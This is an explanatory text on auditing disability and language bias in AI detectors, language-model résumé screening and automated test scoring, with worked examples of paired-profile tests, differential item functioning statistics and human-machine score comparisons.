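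In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays by people taking TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classified the American essays almost perfectly but wrongly labeled an average of about 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. About a fifth of the TOEFL essays were mislabeled by all seven. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share labeled as AI-written fell to about 12 percent.

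The result does not apply to every detector. The two sets of essays differed in topic and in the writers' ages as well as their first language, and the detectors date from early 2023. In 2024, researchers at Educational Testing Service published a larger study using essays from the GRE, an admission test for graduate study. They found that detectors they had trained on such essays were highly accurate and not biased against non-native speakers. It seems that developers can avoid this bias when they know the task and have plenty of human essays from the people they will judge, but a teacher who checks homework on a general-purpose website has neither advantage.

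Even a low error rate produces many false accusations when a detector of AI-written text checks thousands of papers. Turnitin, a company that checks student work for plagiarism, put its detector's false positive rate at about 1 percent. Vanderbilt University calculated that, at this rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022, and it switched the detector off in August 2023. OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector a month earlier because of its low accuracy.

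Examiners who need to know who wrote a text can look at drafts and version history, or have students write a short piece under supervision. Many ask students to explain the work aloud, but this again requires fluent speech, so examiners should let students who stammer or are still learning the language explain it in writing if they prefer.

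## How language models judge people who disclose a disability

A language model can read an application correctly and still judge the applicant unfairly. Suppose Daniel applies for an office job and explains in his cover letter that he spent a fourteen-month gap in employment recovering from depression. The model may rank him below someone with the same skills, as if his illness were evidence that he would do the job badly.

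When software wrongly transcribes Ruth's stammered speech, an auditor can find the error by comparing the transcript with the recording. Daniel's application contains no such error, so to find out whether his illness counted against him, someone has to change what he disclosed and see whether the result changes.

### The paired-profile experiment

Researchers have long studied employers by sending them matched applications that differ in one detail, such as the name, and counting the replies. Auditors can test a language model the same way. They copy a record, add a disability disclosure to one version, and ask the model to choose between the two or score each. The qualifications are identical, so a consistent preference suggests that the disclosure caused it.

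Suppose an auditor takes 200 different résumés and makes two versions of each, one that discloses a disability and one that doesn't. The model chooses the version without the disclosure 116 times and the version with it 84 times.

Preference gap = 116/200 − 84/200 = 58% − 42% = 16 percentage points

A model that chose at random would rarely split the pairs exactly 100 to 100. The standard deviation of the count is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7, so a split of 107 to 93 would be unremarkable. Chance would produce a gap of 16 percentage points or more, in either direction, about 3 percent of the time. With only 20 pairs, chance would produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more (a split of 12 to 8 or wider) about half the time. Running one résumé 200 times does not make up for having few pairs, because it shows only how the model treats that résumé.

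The order of the candidates can also create a gap. If a model picks the first candidate 80 percent of the time, and the auditor always lists the candidate who discloses a disability second, the gap will be 60 points even if the disclosure has no effect. Auditors should test every pair in both orders.

People who test models for bias also have to decide whether to allow ties. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on résumés that hinted at different ethnic backgrounds. When the models had to pick a winner, one comparison gave a selection ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination under the four-fifths rule. When the models could declare a tie, most did so at least 94 percent of the time, and the disparity disappeared. But an employer that makes a model rank every applicant also rules out ties, so a preference that appears only in forced choices can still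 keep someone from getting an interview.

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found that six models' decisions were unstable even when only the presentation of a résumé changed. A good test of disclosure therefore includes a control pair, in which one version gains an irrelevant line about as long as the disclosure, such as membership of a chess club.

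The auditor should test the same output the employer will use. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a rationale for matched versions of 2,484 résumés. Changing the gender and race cues affected the three outputs differently. A model that scores Daniel fairly might still write a summary that puts a manager off.

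### How much disclosure costs an applicant

The first well-known test of this kind on disability used GPT-4, which is now obsolete. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) took a computer science student's CV and added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a society membership, all related to disability. They asked GPT-4 to rank this longer CV against the original for a research job. Although the two CVs differed only in the four added achievements, GPT-4 ranked the longer one first in only 15 of 60 trials. It never ranked the longer CV first in the ten trials where the added items mentioned autism.

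GPT-4's explanations described the candidate's research as narrow or suggested that advocacy distracted from technical work. These explanations may not reveal what caused a ranking, but they could still mislead a manager who reads them. The study used only one CV, one job and ten trials per condition. GPT-4 was unreliable even without a disclosure, since it ranked one of two identical CVs higher in three of ten trials.

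Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested the form many companies use to ask applicants whether they have a disability. They gave five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2, three candidates with the same name, gender and race. One had answered yes, one had answered no, and one had declined to answer. They told each model that all three had similar qualifications and instructed it to select only one.

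In about 102,000 samples covering 16 occupations, five language models chose between a candidate who said they had a disability, one who said they did not, and one who declined to answer. A model that ignored these answers would choose each candidate about a third of the time, but all five chose the candidate without a disability most often. Declining to answer gave little protection. Llama and Mistral preferred candidates who declined to those who said yes, but GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. In one explanation, Mistral credited the candidate without a disability with having "built a career without needing accommodations".

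The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a real application, because the models could not declare a tie and the disability answer was the only difference they could use to choose. An employer can also easily avoid this particular problem by not giving these answers to the screening model, which does not need them. Companies say they collect them to monitor diversity.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. Across 177 occupations, 29 models each made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. Every résumé stated whether the candidate reported a disability. The researchers used regression to separate the effect of that statement from the effects of education, experience and skills.

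The 20 models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often on average than equally qualified candidates without a disability. That is roughly the effect of having six months less education. Between two equal candidates, the models would choose the disabled one about 48.3 percent of the time, a preference gap of 3.3 points.

An employer could easily miss a gap of that size. It would have to test about 3,500 pairs for a 3.3-point gap to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about 7,000 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If a test of 200 pairs finds no gap, that rules out only a large bias. The gap is also an average across models, some of which favoured disabled candidates, so an employer can't assume that it applies to the model it uses.

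Human employers appear to be much worse. In the experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, applicants who disclosed a disability received 41 percent fewer positive responses. The two figures measure different things, since real employers could reject everyone while the models had to choose one of two. Still, the difference is large enough that replacing the software with an unaided manager could leave Daniel worse off.

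Wang and colleagues blame alignment, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. In ten comparisons of a model before and after this training, the disability penalty grew by 152 percent. But the weight the models gave to qualifications grew by 235 to 352 percent, because they had largely ignored qualifications before the training. Measured in years of education, the penalty fell from about 1.6 to 0.9. Training made the models' choices more sensitive to nearly everything in the résumé, including disability.

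Reporting a disability lowered the odds of selection more for candidates with no work experience (about 11 percent) than for those with some (about 7 percent). The larger figure does not show what happens to someone like Daniel, who has worked but has a gap between two jobs. But disabled people who have struggled to get a first job are likely to have no work experience to report.

OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the study did not test any of Anthropic's Claude models. The other experiments described here mostly used older or smaller models. An employer that adopts a current model therefore has to run its own paired test and repeat it when the vendor changes the model.

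### Praise and lowered expectations

A model can also misjudge a disabled person by praising them too generously. Glazko and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations used the word "commendable" only when describing the CVs that mentioned disability, usually next to a criticism.

In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of language on a larger scale. They asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, to write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The 2,820 conversations covered candidates who were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and many of the profiles also specified gender, nationality or caste. The researchers checked labels from a version of GPT-5 against those of experts, then used the model to label each conversation for eight kinds of harm.

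At least one of the eight harms appeared in 99.7 percent of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3 percent (26 of 60) of those where the profile mentioned no disability or other identity. The invented managers often doubted whether a blind developer could use the company's tools. They credited autistic candidates with unusual focus, and in one conversation wondered whether they had found "someone who writes bug-free code". That expectation would hold an autistic developer to a higher standard than his colleagues, and he would fall short of it if his code had an ordinary number of bugs.

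One of the harms counted in the 99.7 percent figure is presenting technology as a way to overcome disability. The researchers' example is a remark that candidates with the right tools can be just as productive as anyone else, which many managers would consider supportive. The study also measured what the models wrote rather than whom they would hire, and a patronising conversation may end in a job offer. It found that four widely used filters for toxic language flagged none of the conversations, so an employer can't rely on such a filter to catch this problem.

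Models that comment on students' work show a similar pattern. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models give feedback on the same 600 eighth-grade essays, with and without information about the student. When the prompt mentioned a learning disability, the feedback tended to contain more praise, less substantive criticism and assumptions of limited ability. The prompt asked for comments suited to the student's needs, so some change was appropriate. But a student with dyslexia who needs gentler comments on spelling may need as much criticism of her argument as anyone else.

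The study examined comments, not marks. If a model also marked such a student leniently, her score would be too high, and her teacher might not realise that she needed help. Leaving the disability out of the prompt may not prevent this. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which essay scorers picked up signs of a student's background from writing style alone.

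In Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, the disabled person is the one asking the questions. The researchers gave 21 models 234 everyday questions and 2,106 versions that mentioned a disability, and had another model rate the answers. They then calculated:

Share of worse answers = pairs in which the disability version scored at least 5 percent lower ÷ all pairs

The share of answers that got worse ranged from 23 to 57 percent, depending on the model. Random variation alone would produce a share above zero, because the formula doesn't count answers that improved. But the average ratings also fell, which random variation would not explain. Some answers recommended screen readers to people with hearing impairments. If an employer's chatbot answers applicants' questions about the assessment, a deaf applicant might ask about captions and get advice meant for someone who is blind.

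An automated interviewer can also fail by ignoring a disclosure. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of applicants' experiences, quotes someone who disclosed anxiety and ADHD and concluded that automated systems do not care about such conditions. Other applicants kept their conditions to themselves. If Ruth tells an automated interviewer that she stammers, it should wait longer before treating a pause as the end of her answer. Her disclosure should not change how it rates what she says.

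### Instructions and further training

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Glazko and colleagues repeated their experiment using a version of GPT-4 with written instructions to understand disability justice and avoid assumptions about people's abilities. The table shows how often each version ranked the CV with the extra achievements first.

| Disability mentioned | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instructions |
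|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The instructions helped deaf candidates a great deal but did not help candidates with depression. An employer that checked only the overall figure would think it had mostly solved the problem, even though someone like Daniel was no better off. The experiment also can't show whether the instructions removed a prejudice or added a preference, because the CV that mentioned disability was the stronger one.

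Instructions have a mixed record in research on race and gender as well. Keita and colleagues cite one study in which instructions hid bias only on the surface, and another in which simple instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. In the second study, the remaining bias favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. An employer should therefore test its exact prompt with realistic documents. When records are identical, the gap between candidates who disclose a disability and those who don't should be close to zero. When one candidate is clearly better, the model should choose that candidate, whether or not they disclosed a disability.

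More detailed instructions can have side effects. Panda and colleagues gave two models a list of assistive technologies for each type of impairment. Most ratings of answers about speech impairments improved, but ratings of answers about vision fell in eight of twelve comparisons, though usually only slightly. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for bias by ethnicity and gender, and found that asking models to explain their decisions may increase it.

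Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Wang and colleagues looked for a cause of the disability penalty in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. Among about 110,000 safety examples, those that argued for the equal standing of disabled people were 34 percent less common than those about gender and 40 percent less common than those about race. It would be sensible to test whether adding more such examples reduces the penalty, which the researchers did not do.

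Phutane and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to detect the eight harms in their study. On 60 conversations held back for testing, its agreement with experts ranged from 0.71 to 0.91 depending on the harm, where 1 is perfect agreement. An employer could use such a detector to check written summaries before a manager sees them, but it would not correct a ranking that had already put Daniel too low.

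### Removing the disclosure

Deleting mentions of disability to stop a model from penalising it works for the separate disclosure form, but a résumé contains many other traces, such as a scholarship for blind students, volunteering for a mental health charity, a period of part-time work or a long employment gap. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* rely on this kind of proxy.

Most research on how much such traces reveal is about characteristics other than disability. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao kept the stated languages identical and varied only a short passage about activities and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic background in 76 percent of cases overall, and in every case where the clues were explicit. When the clues were faint, the rate ranged from 9 to 69 percent depending on the model. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender was still detectable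 in German résumés written by language models, even after the researchers anonymised them and made the wording gender-neutral.

A model that can detect a characteristic does not necessarily act on it. Chen and Xiao found that any common effect of ethnic background on suitability scores was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Tan, Khoo and colleagues, by contrast, found systematic differences in outcomes when anonymised résumés kept clues such as hobbies and volunteering. Chen and Xiao may have found so little effect because their candidates all met every mandatory requirement and most models shortlisted all of them, which left little room for a difference to appear. Neither study tested disability, so an employer should not assume that clues to a disability are harmless.

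A disabled student who deletes every CV item that mentions her disability can also remove evidence of her ability. She would be left with the original CV from Glazko and colleagues' experiment, which lacks a leadership award and a scholarship. GPT-4 preferred that version, but a fair evaluator would rank her lower for leaving out the award and scholarship.

An employer that hides Daniel's illness to protect him could also make him look unreliable, because deleting his explanation leaves the gap in place. Suppose that 20 percent of applicants with a gap of more than a year lost their last job because of poor work. A screener that had learned this pattern would have grounds to rate Daniel lower. His explanation, especially if a former manager confirmed it, would remove most of those grounds.

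*BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others. All ten leaned towards yes, GPT-5.2 most strongly. But a model can agree with that statement and still rank Daniel lower when it compares him with someone else. The researchers also knew of no study that had directly established whether people with gaps perform as well once hired, so the models' answer has as little direct evidence behind it as the usual suspicion that they perform worse.

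An employer can test how a model treats employment gaps by giving it four versions of each record, which should all show the same total experience: one with continuous employment, one with an unexplained gap, one with a gap explained by illness, and one with a gap of the same length explained by caring for a relative. If the unexplained gap scores below continuous employment, the model is penalising the gap, and the employer could give it total years of relevant work instead of dates. If illness scores below caring, the model is penalising the reason for the gap. If illness scores above the unexplained gap, deleting the explanation would lower the applicant's score.

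The last two results can occur together, and then neither keeping nor deleting the explanation is satisfactory. Staff could replace it with a neutral note, such as "career break for reasons unrelated to performance", which would give the model the relevant fact without the diagnosis. The employer would need to test this wording too, since Kamruzzaman and Kim's results show that a model may also penalise someone for declining to give details.

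## Testing questions and scores for bias against groups

An auditor can copy Daniel's application and change one line, but can't find out how Ruth would have scored without her stammer. For tests and recordings, auditors therefore usually compare groups of real people. Because the groups may differ in the ability being tested, the standard methods compare people of roughly equal ability. These methods work well for large groups whose members are easy to identify, but groups of disabled people are often small, and often nobody knows who belongs to them.

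### Separating bias from a difference in ability

Suppose 66 percent of sighted candidates answer a science question correctly, but only 40 percent of candidates with low vision do. The question may depend on a faint graph, or the candidates with low vision may have learned less science, perhaps because their schools had few textbooks they could read. In the second case, the question measures a real difference in knowledge, and the unfairness happened at school.

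Differential item functioning (DIF) means that a question is harder for one group than for another among people of equal ability. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, give the condition a fair question has to meet, which amounts to this:

Chance of a right answer, given ability and group = chance of a right answer, given ability alone

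Since nobody can observe ability directly, analysts normally use the total score on the test in its place.

A question can show DIF and still be fair. For example, if one group taking a mathematics test has been taught less geometry than algebra, the geometry questions will show DIF even though they belong in the test. Statisticians can find the questions that show DIF, but someone who understands what the test is meant to measure has to decide whether the cause is relevant to it.

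### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The Mantel-Haenszel method is the most widely used test for DIF. The analyst sorts candidates into levels by total score and compares the two groups within each level. Here are invented counts for the science question, with three levels to keep the arithmetic short, though a real analysis would normally use more.

| Total score | Sighted, right (A) | Sighted, wrong (B) | Low vision, right (C) | Low vision, wrong (D) | Everyone (N) |
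|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 | 180 | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| Middle | 480 | 320 | 90 | 110 | 1,000 |
| High | 720 | 180 | 60 | 40 | 1,000 |

Sighted candidates answer correctly more often at every level (40 percent against 25, 60 against 45, and 80 against 60). If the 500 candidates with low vision had matched the sighted rate at each level, 280 of them, or 56 percent, would have answered correctly. So their lower total scores account for 10 points of the 26-point gap, and something about this question accounts for the other 16.

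The method combines the levels into one odds ratio, where odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones:

Odds ratio = sum of (A × D ÷ N) ÷ sum of (B × C ÷ N)

Top: 120 × 150 ÷ 500 + 480 × 110 ÷ 1,000 + 720 × 40 ÷ 1,000 = 36 + 52.8 + 28.8 = 117.6

Bottom: 180 × 50 ÷ 500 + 320 × 90 ÷ 1,000 + 180 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 18 + 28.8 + 10.8 = 57.6

Odds ratio = 117.6 ÷ 57.6 = 2.04

A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Here a sighted candidate has about twice the odds of answering correctly as a candidate with low vision and a similar total score. Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the ratio to its delta scale, which it uses for the difficulty of questions:

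DIF in delta units = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio) = −2.35 × 0.714 = −1.68

The minus sign means that the question is harder for the group of concern. ETS treats DIF as negligible if its absolute value is below 1 or it is not significantly different from zero, large if its absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and moderate otherwise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the science question runs from −2.18 to −1.17, so its DIF is large. Reviewers would notice the graph and either redraw it or drop the question.

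*A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) examines how strict the rules for flagging questions should be. A stricter rule flags fewer fair questions but misses more biased ones. On a test of 40 fair questions, an analyst who uses the usual 5 percent significance level will flag about two by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a 2020 study from the testing company ACT, describes the same tradeoff in real tests. When analysts flag only about 5 percent of questions, a good share of the flags may be false alarms, but raising the threshold also means missing more questions with real differential item functioning.

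### When the disadvantage depends on ability

The Mantel-Haenszel method produces one figure for all levels, so it can miss a question that works against only some members of a group. Candidates who know little science will mostly get the graph question wrong whether or not they can see the graph. Those who know a lot lose marks they would otherwise have earned. Logistic regression can detect this pattern:

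ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G)

Here p is the chance of a right answer, S is the total score in standard deviations from the average, and G is 1 for candidates with low vision and 0 for the rest. If b₃ is zero, the disadvantage, given by b₂, is the same at every score. Psychometricians call this uniform DIF. If b₃ is not zero, the disadvantage changes with the score.

Suppose b₀ is 0, b₁ is 1, and b₂ and b₃ are both −0.5. Among candidates one standard deviation below average, both groups have a 27 percent chance of answering correctly. At the average, sighted candidates have a 50 percent chance and those with low vision 38 percent. At one standard deviation above average, the chances are 73 and 50 percent. An employer that selects only high scorers would be choosing from the range where the question most disadvantages candidates with low vision.

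To test for DIF, the analyst fits the equation with and without the last two terms and checks whether adding them improves the fit by more than chance would. In a very large sample, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so the analyst should also look at the size of the effect.

Measurement invariance applies the same idea to a whole set of questions or tasks. The usual model is:

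Score on a task = intercept + loading × ability + error

The loading is how steeply the score rises with ability, and the intercept is the expected score for a person of average ability. Researchers fit the model to both groups and require them to have the same general structure, then also the same loadings, then the same intercepts, and sometimes the same amount of error. If the fit gets clearly worse when a requirement is added, the groups differ in that respect.

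The intercepts matter most for comparing people. Suppose a role play has a loading of 2 in both groups, but an intercept of 6 for hearing applicants and 5 for deaf ones. A deaf applicant then scores a point less than an equally able hearing one, even though the exercise seems to work because better applicants score higher in both groups.

### DIF studies of disabled test takers

*Examining the Impact of Accommodations and Universal Design on Test Accessibility* (Kavanaugh, 2017) reviews DIF studies of American school tests and reports one that Kavanaugh carried out herself. The table gives some of the earlier results, followed by hers.

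| Test | Group studied | Questions with DIF | Direction for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, reading and mathematics | Students with accommodations | 13 of 22 | 7 harder, 6 easier |
| Missouri, grade 3 reading | Had questions read aloud | 19 of 41 | Not given |
| Missouri, grade 4 mathematics | Had questions read aloud | 6 of 32 | Not given |
| State mathematics test, grade 9 | Learning disability, extra time | 22 of 29 | 9 harder, 13 easier |
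| English test, grade 4 | Learning disability, read aloud | 9 of 81 | 5 harder, 4 easier |
| State English test, grade 8 | Visual impairment, braille or large print | 9 of 75, 1 of them large | Mixed |
| New England science, grade 11 | Accommodations on paper | 1 of 33 | Harder |
| New England science, grade 11 | Accommodations on computer | 5 of 33 | 2 harder, 3 easier |

The studies used different methods and thresholds, so these counts can't be used to rank the tests. Kavanaugh's results show how much the threshold matters. For each question, she divided the difference in difficulty between groups by its standard error and flagged ratios above 3. With a threshold of 2, she would have flagged 9 questions on paper and 8 on computer, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

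The Missouri researchers made the most informative comparison. Of the 41 reading questions, they found DIF in 19 for students who heard the questions read aloud, in 10 for students who had special education plans for reading but took the test without this help, and in 1 for general education students whose ability matched that of the students with plans. Low ability alone therefore does not explain the result. But schools had chosen who would hear the questions, presumably those who struggled most with print, so the researchers could not separate the effect of reading aloud from the effect of whatever led schools to choose those students.

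DIF can also mean that a test has become more accurate for the group with accommodations. If an accommodation removes a barrier from only some questions, those questions will look easier for the students who received it. In the grade 9 study, which compared 1,250 students in each group, skill in particular areas of mathematics explained the differences better than extra time did. So the 22 questions out of 29 that showed DIF were not necessarily unfair.

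Sometimes a question's content suggests why it is harder or easier for one group. The researchers who studied students with visual impairments noticed that passages on subjects such as photography may have put these students at a disadvantage, while questions involving metaphor seemed easier for them. Kavanaugh found no such pattern. The question that was harder for both of her accommodated groups used a line graph with several labels, but other questions with similar graphs were not harder for them.

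She also tested the science test for measurement invariance, comparing 2,000 students who had no accommodations, 2,343 who had them on paper and 656 who used a computer program with built-in aids. In a formal statistical test, the loadings differed between the students without accommodations and each of the other groups. Because that statistical test detects even small differences in large samples, she relied on other measures of fit, nearly all of which were good, and concluded that the science test measured much the same thing in every group.

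That conclusion is somewhat generous for the computer group. Its scores had a reliability of 0.63, compared with 0.80 for students without accommodations, and five of the 33 questions had no significant relationship to the ability the test was supposed to measure. The invariance steps covered loadings and error but not intercepts, so the only evidence about equal difficulty comes from her DIF analysis.

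### Comparing machine scores with human marks

When software marks an essay or a spoken answer, bias can enter through the marking as well as through the question. Auditors can look for it by having people mark the same answers. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed the checks that much of the testing industry adopted. The main one for fairness is the standardised mean difference, which an auditor calculates separately for each group:

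Standardised difference = (average machine score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation

They suggested calculating a pooled standard deviation by averaging the variances of the human and machine scores and taking the square root. Suppose human raters give deaf candidates an average of 3.4 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the machine gives them 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The pooled standard deviation is √((0.81 + 0.49) ÷ 2), or 0.81, so the standardised difference is −0.2 ÷ 0.81 = −0.25. Williamson and colleagues recommended a limit of 0.10 in either direction for any group, so this scorer would fail. For all candidates together, the limit is 0.15, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*.

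The statistic is still in use. It is one of three measures in the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, an evaluation of machine scoring in the state's school tests. Johnson and McCaffrey cite a 2012 study that used it to compare language groups and found that a machine gave Chinese examinees higher scores than human raters did, and Arabic and Hindi speakers lower ones.

There is little comparable work on disability. Loukina and Buzick (2017), in *Use of Automated Scoring in Spoken Language Assessments for Test Takers*, compared human scores with those of SpeechRater, ETS's speech scorer, on answers from the TOEFL English test. They studied candidates with documented speech or hearing impairments, and others whose answers had made raters suspect a speech impairment. Speech recognition made more errors for these candidates, but SpeechRater tended to score them higher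 than the human raters did.

This was a small exploratory study, and the gap does not show which score was wrong. SpeechRater may have missed real problems with a candidate's English, or the raters may have marked people down for an impairment unrelated to their English. Johnson and McCaffrey, whose methods assume that the human marks are fair, call it imperative to check this first. For Ruth's interview, the employer would need raters who know what a stammer sounds like and have instructions not to score it.

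The standardised difference has a second weakness, which Johnson and McCaffrey show algebraically. A scorer that predicts human marks imperfectly pulls its predictions toward the overall average. Suppose it captures 80 percent of the variation in the marks people deserve, and a group's average is half a standard deviation below everyone else's. The scorer will put the group only 0.4 below, a difference of +0.10, even though it treats equally good answers alike. If it also takes 0.10 off for stammering, the two effects cancel and the measured difference is zero.

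This effect might even explain part of Loukina and Buzick's result, if the candidates with impairments had below-average human marks.

A better check follows the logic of DIF and asks whether the machine gives equal marks to answers that deserve equal marks. Johnson and McCaffrey call this separation. They reject the simpler requirement that every group should have the same distribution of scores, because groups can really differ in the skill. One way to test for separation is a regression:

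Machine score = b₀ + b₁ × deserved mark + b₂ × group + error

If b₂ is −0.3, the machine takes 0.3 points off answers from that group. The deserved mark is the average an answer would get from all possible raters, so nobody can observe it. Using one rater's mark in its place can make the machine appear biased against a group with a lower average. Johnson and McCaffrey's correction for rater error requires two human marks on at least some of the answers. They also offer a version based on the measurement invariance model, which tests whether the intercept, loading and error in the machine's scores are the same in each group.

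Following ETS guidance from 2021, they advise setting a limit according to how people will use the score, how much depends on it and how much the answer contributes to the total. More error is acceptable in a scorer that helps a teacher choose practice exercises than in one that decides who gets a licence. They do not offer a specific new limit to replace 0.10.

An auditor should also check how accurate the machine is, because errors in both directions can leave a group's average untouched. Casabianca and colleagues studied this measure:

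Proportional reduction in error = 1 − (average squared gap between machine score and deserved mark ÷ variance of deserved marks)

On the new measure, 1 means perfect prediction. The researchers found a question that scored only 0.25, although human and machine marks agreed well on the usual statistic (0.86, where 0.70 is the customary minimum) and the standardised difference was 0.01. They knew of no accepted cut-off for the new measure, but an auditor could still calculate the measure separately for people who stammer and compare the result with everyone else's.

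When a scorer treats a group differently, the auditor can compare individual features among people with the same score. In Ruth's case, this would point to pace. However, if two features put a group at an equal disadvantage, both can look fair, because each lowers the score that the auditor uses for matching. Language models have no list of features to examine, so auditors have to rely more on the comparison with human marks when testing them.

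### Small and mixed groups

The science question had 500 candidates with low vision, more than most employers or licensing boards will ever see. A sample one-tenth the size would have 50 candidates with low vision and 200 sighted candidates. If the percentages stayed the same, the odds ratio would still be 2.04 and the DIF −1.68, but both estimates would be much less certain.

| Sample | DIF | 95 percent interval | ETS class |
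|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with low vision, 2,000 sighted | −1.68 | −1.17 to −2.18 | Large |
| 50 with low vision, 200 sighted | −1.68 | −0.09 to −3.27 | Negligible |

The true figure could now be close to zero or twice the threshold for large DIF. The standard Mantel-Haenszel significance test, which includes a small correction for whole-number counts, gives a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The ETS rule therefore classes the DIF from the same faint graph as negligible, and a report that lists only flagged questions would leave this question out.

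Adding sighted candidates hardly narrows the interval. With 50 candidates who have low vision and all 2,000 sighted ones, it still runs from about −0.2 to −3.1, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

The earlier example of an employer with 5,000 applicants also had a group of 50, the applicants who stammer. If human and machine scores correlate at 0.75, the standardised difference between them for a group of 50 has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, which is twice the limit being tested. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take nearly 800 people. The employer doesn't have that many applicants who stammer, but a vendor with a hundred such customers might, if it could identify them.

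Analysts who combine everyone with a disability into one group can miss differential item functioning (DIF), because a question may be harder for people with one disability and easier for people with another. Suppose a question explains a process with a picture instead of text. Among candidates of equal ability, 60 percent of non-disabled people answer correctly, compared with 40 percent of those with low vision and 80 percent of those with dyslexia. If the two disabled groups are the same size, their combined figure is also 60 percent, so the analyst finds no DIF.

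Narrower diagnoses do not fully solve this, because students with the same diagnosis can need different things, as Kavanaugh's review of the research points out. Among the students with accommodations in her study, about 87 percent of those who took the test on a computer had the program read it aloud, while 16 percent of those who took it on paper had a person read it to them. Grouping people by how they take the test, such as everyone who uses a screen reader, often makes more sense than grouping them by diagnosis.

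Analysts count people who have not disclosed a disability as non-disabled. For a rare condition, this has little effect on the comparison. If 1 percent of the comparison group have undisclosed low vision and answer correctly 40 percent of the time instead of 60, the group's average falls to 59.8 percent. For a common condition such as ADHD or anxiety, 20 percent of the comparison group might be affected, and a true gap of 20 points would appear as only 16. The larger problem is probably that people who disclose differ from those who don't. They may have more severe conditions, or parents who could pay for a diagnosis, so results for them may not hold for the rest.

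### When the whole test is biased

All these DIF methods depend on the matching score. If small print lowers the scores of candidates with low vision by the same amount on every question, it lowers their totals too. The analyst then compares them with sighted people who know less, so each question looks fair.

The history student with low vision from the first section shows how misleading this can be. She knew 80 percent of the material but ran out of time after 30 of the 50 questions and scored 24. An analyst would match people like her with others who scored 24, most of whom know about half the material. Suppose those others answer 48 percent of the questions correctly throughout the test. On the first 30 questions, the students with low vision get 80 percent right, compared with 48 percent for their matches. On the last 20, they get none right, compared with 48 percent again. The advantage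 and the disadvantage are both 9.6 marks, so the analyst might conclude that the DIF cancels out and the test as a whole is fair, even though each of these students lost 16 marks by running out of time.

This is a reason for caution about the mixed directions in the table of DIF studies. When analysts match people on the same questions they are testing, the method itself produces some balance between questions that seem harder for a group and questions that seem easier. Kavanaugh is somewhat reassured that the flagged questions did not consistently favour one group, but that balance can't show that the total score is right.

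Analysts can partly correct for this through refinement, which means removing the flagged questions from the matching score and running the analysis again. This works when a few questions are biased and the rest are sound. If the problem is the print, the time limit or the microphone, it may affect every question and leave no sound ones to match on. The analyst then needs evidence from outside the test, such as coursework or a work sample that each person completed in a format they could use. That evidence can have the same barrier, so someone has to check how it was collected.

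### Why the four-fifths rule is a poor guide to disability

Many vendors still check only whether their selection rates pass the four-fifths rule. The rule is unreliable with small numbers of people. It also compares pass rates without matching people on ability, so a fair test can fail it and a test that seriously mismeasures some people can pass.

Suppose an employer knows that 500 of its applicants are disabled. The interview software works normally for 450 of them, and the employer calls back 45, or 10 percent, the same rate as for non-disabled applicants. The other 50 stammer, and the software rejects them all. The callback rate for disabled applicants is then 45 out of 500, or 9 percent, which is 0.9 times the rate for non-disabled applicants. The software passes comfortably despite rejecting everyone who stammers.

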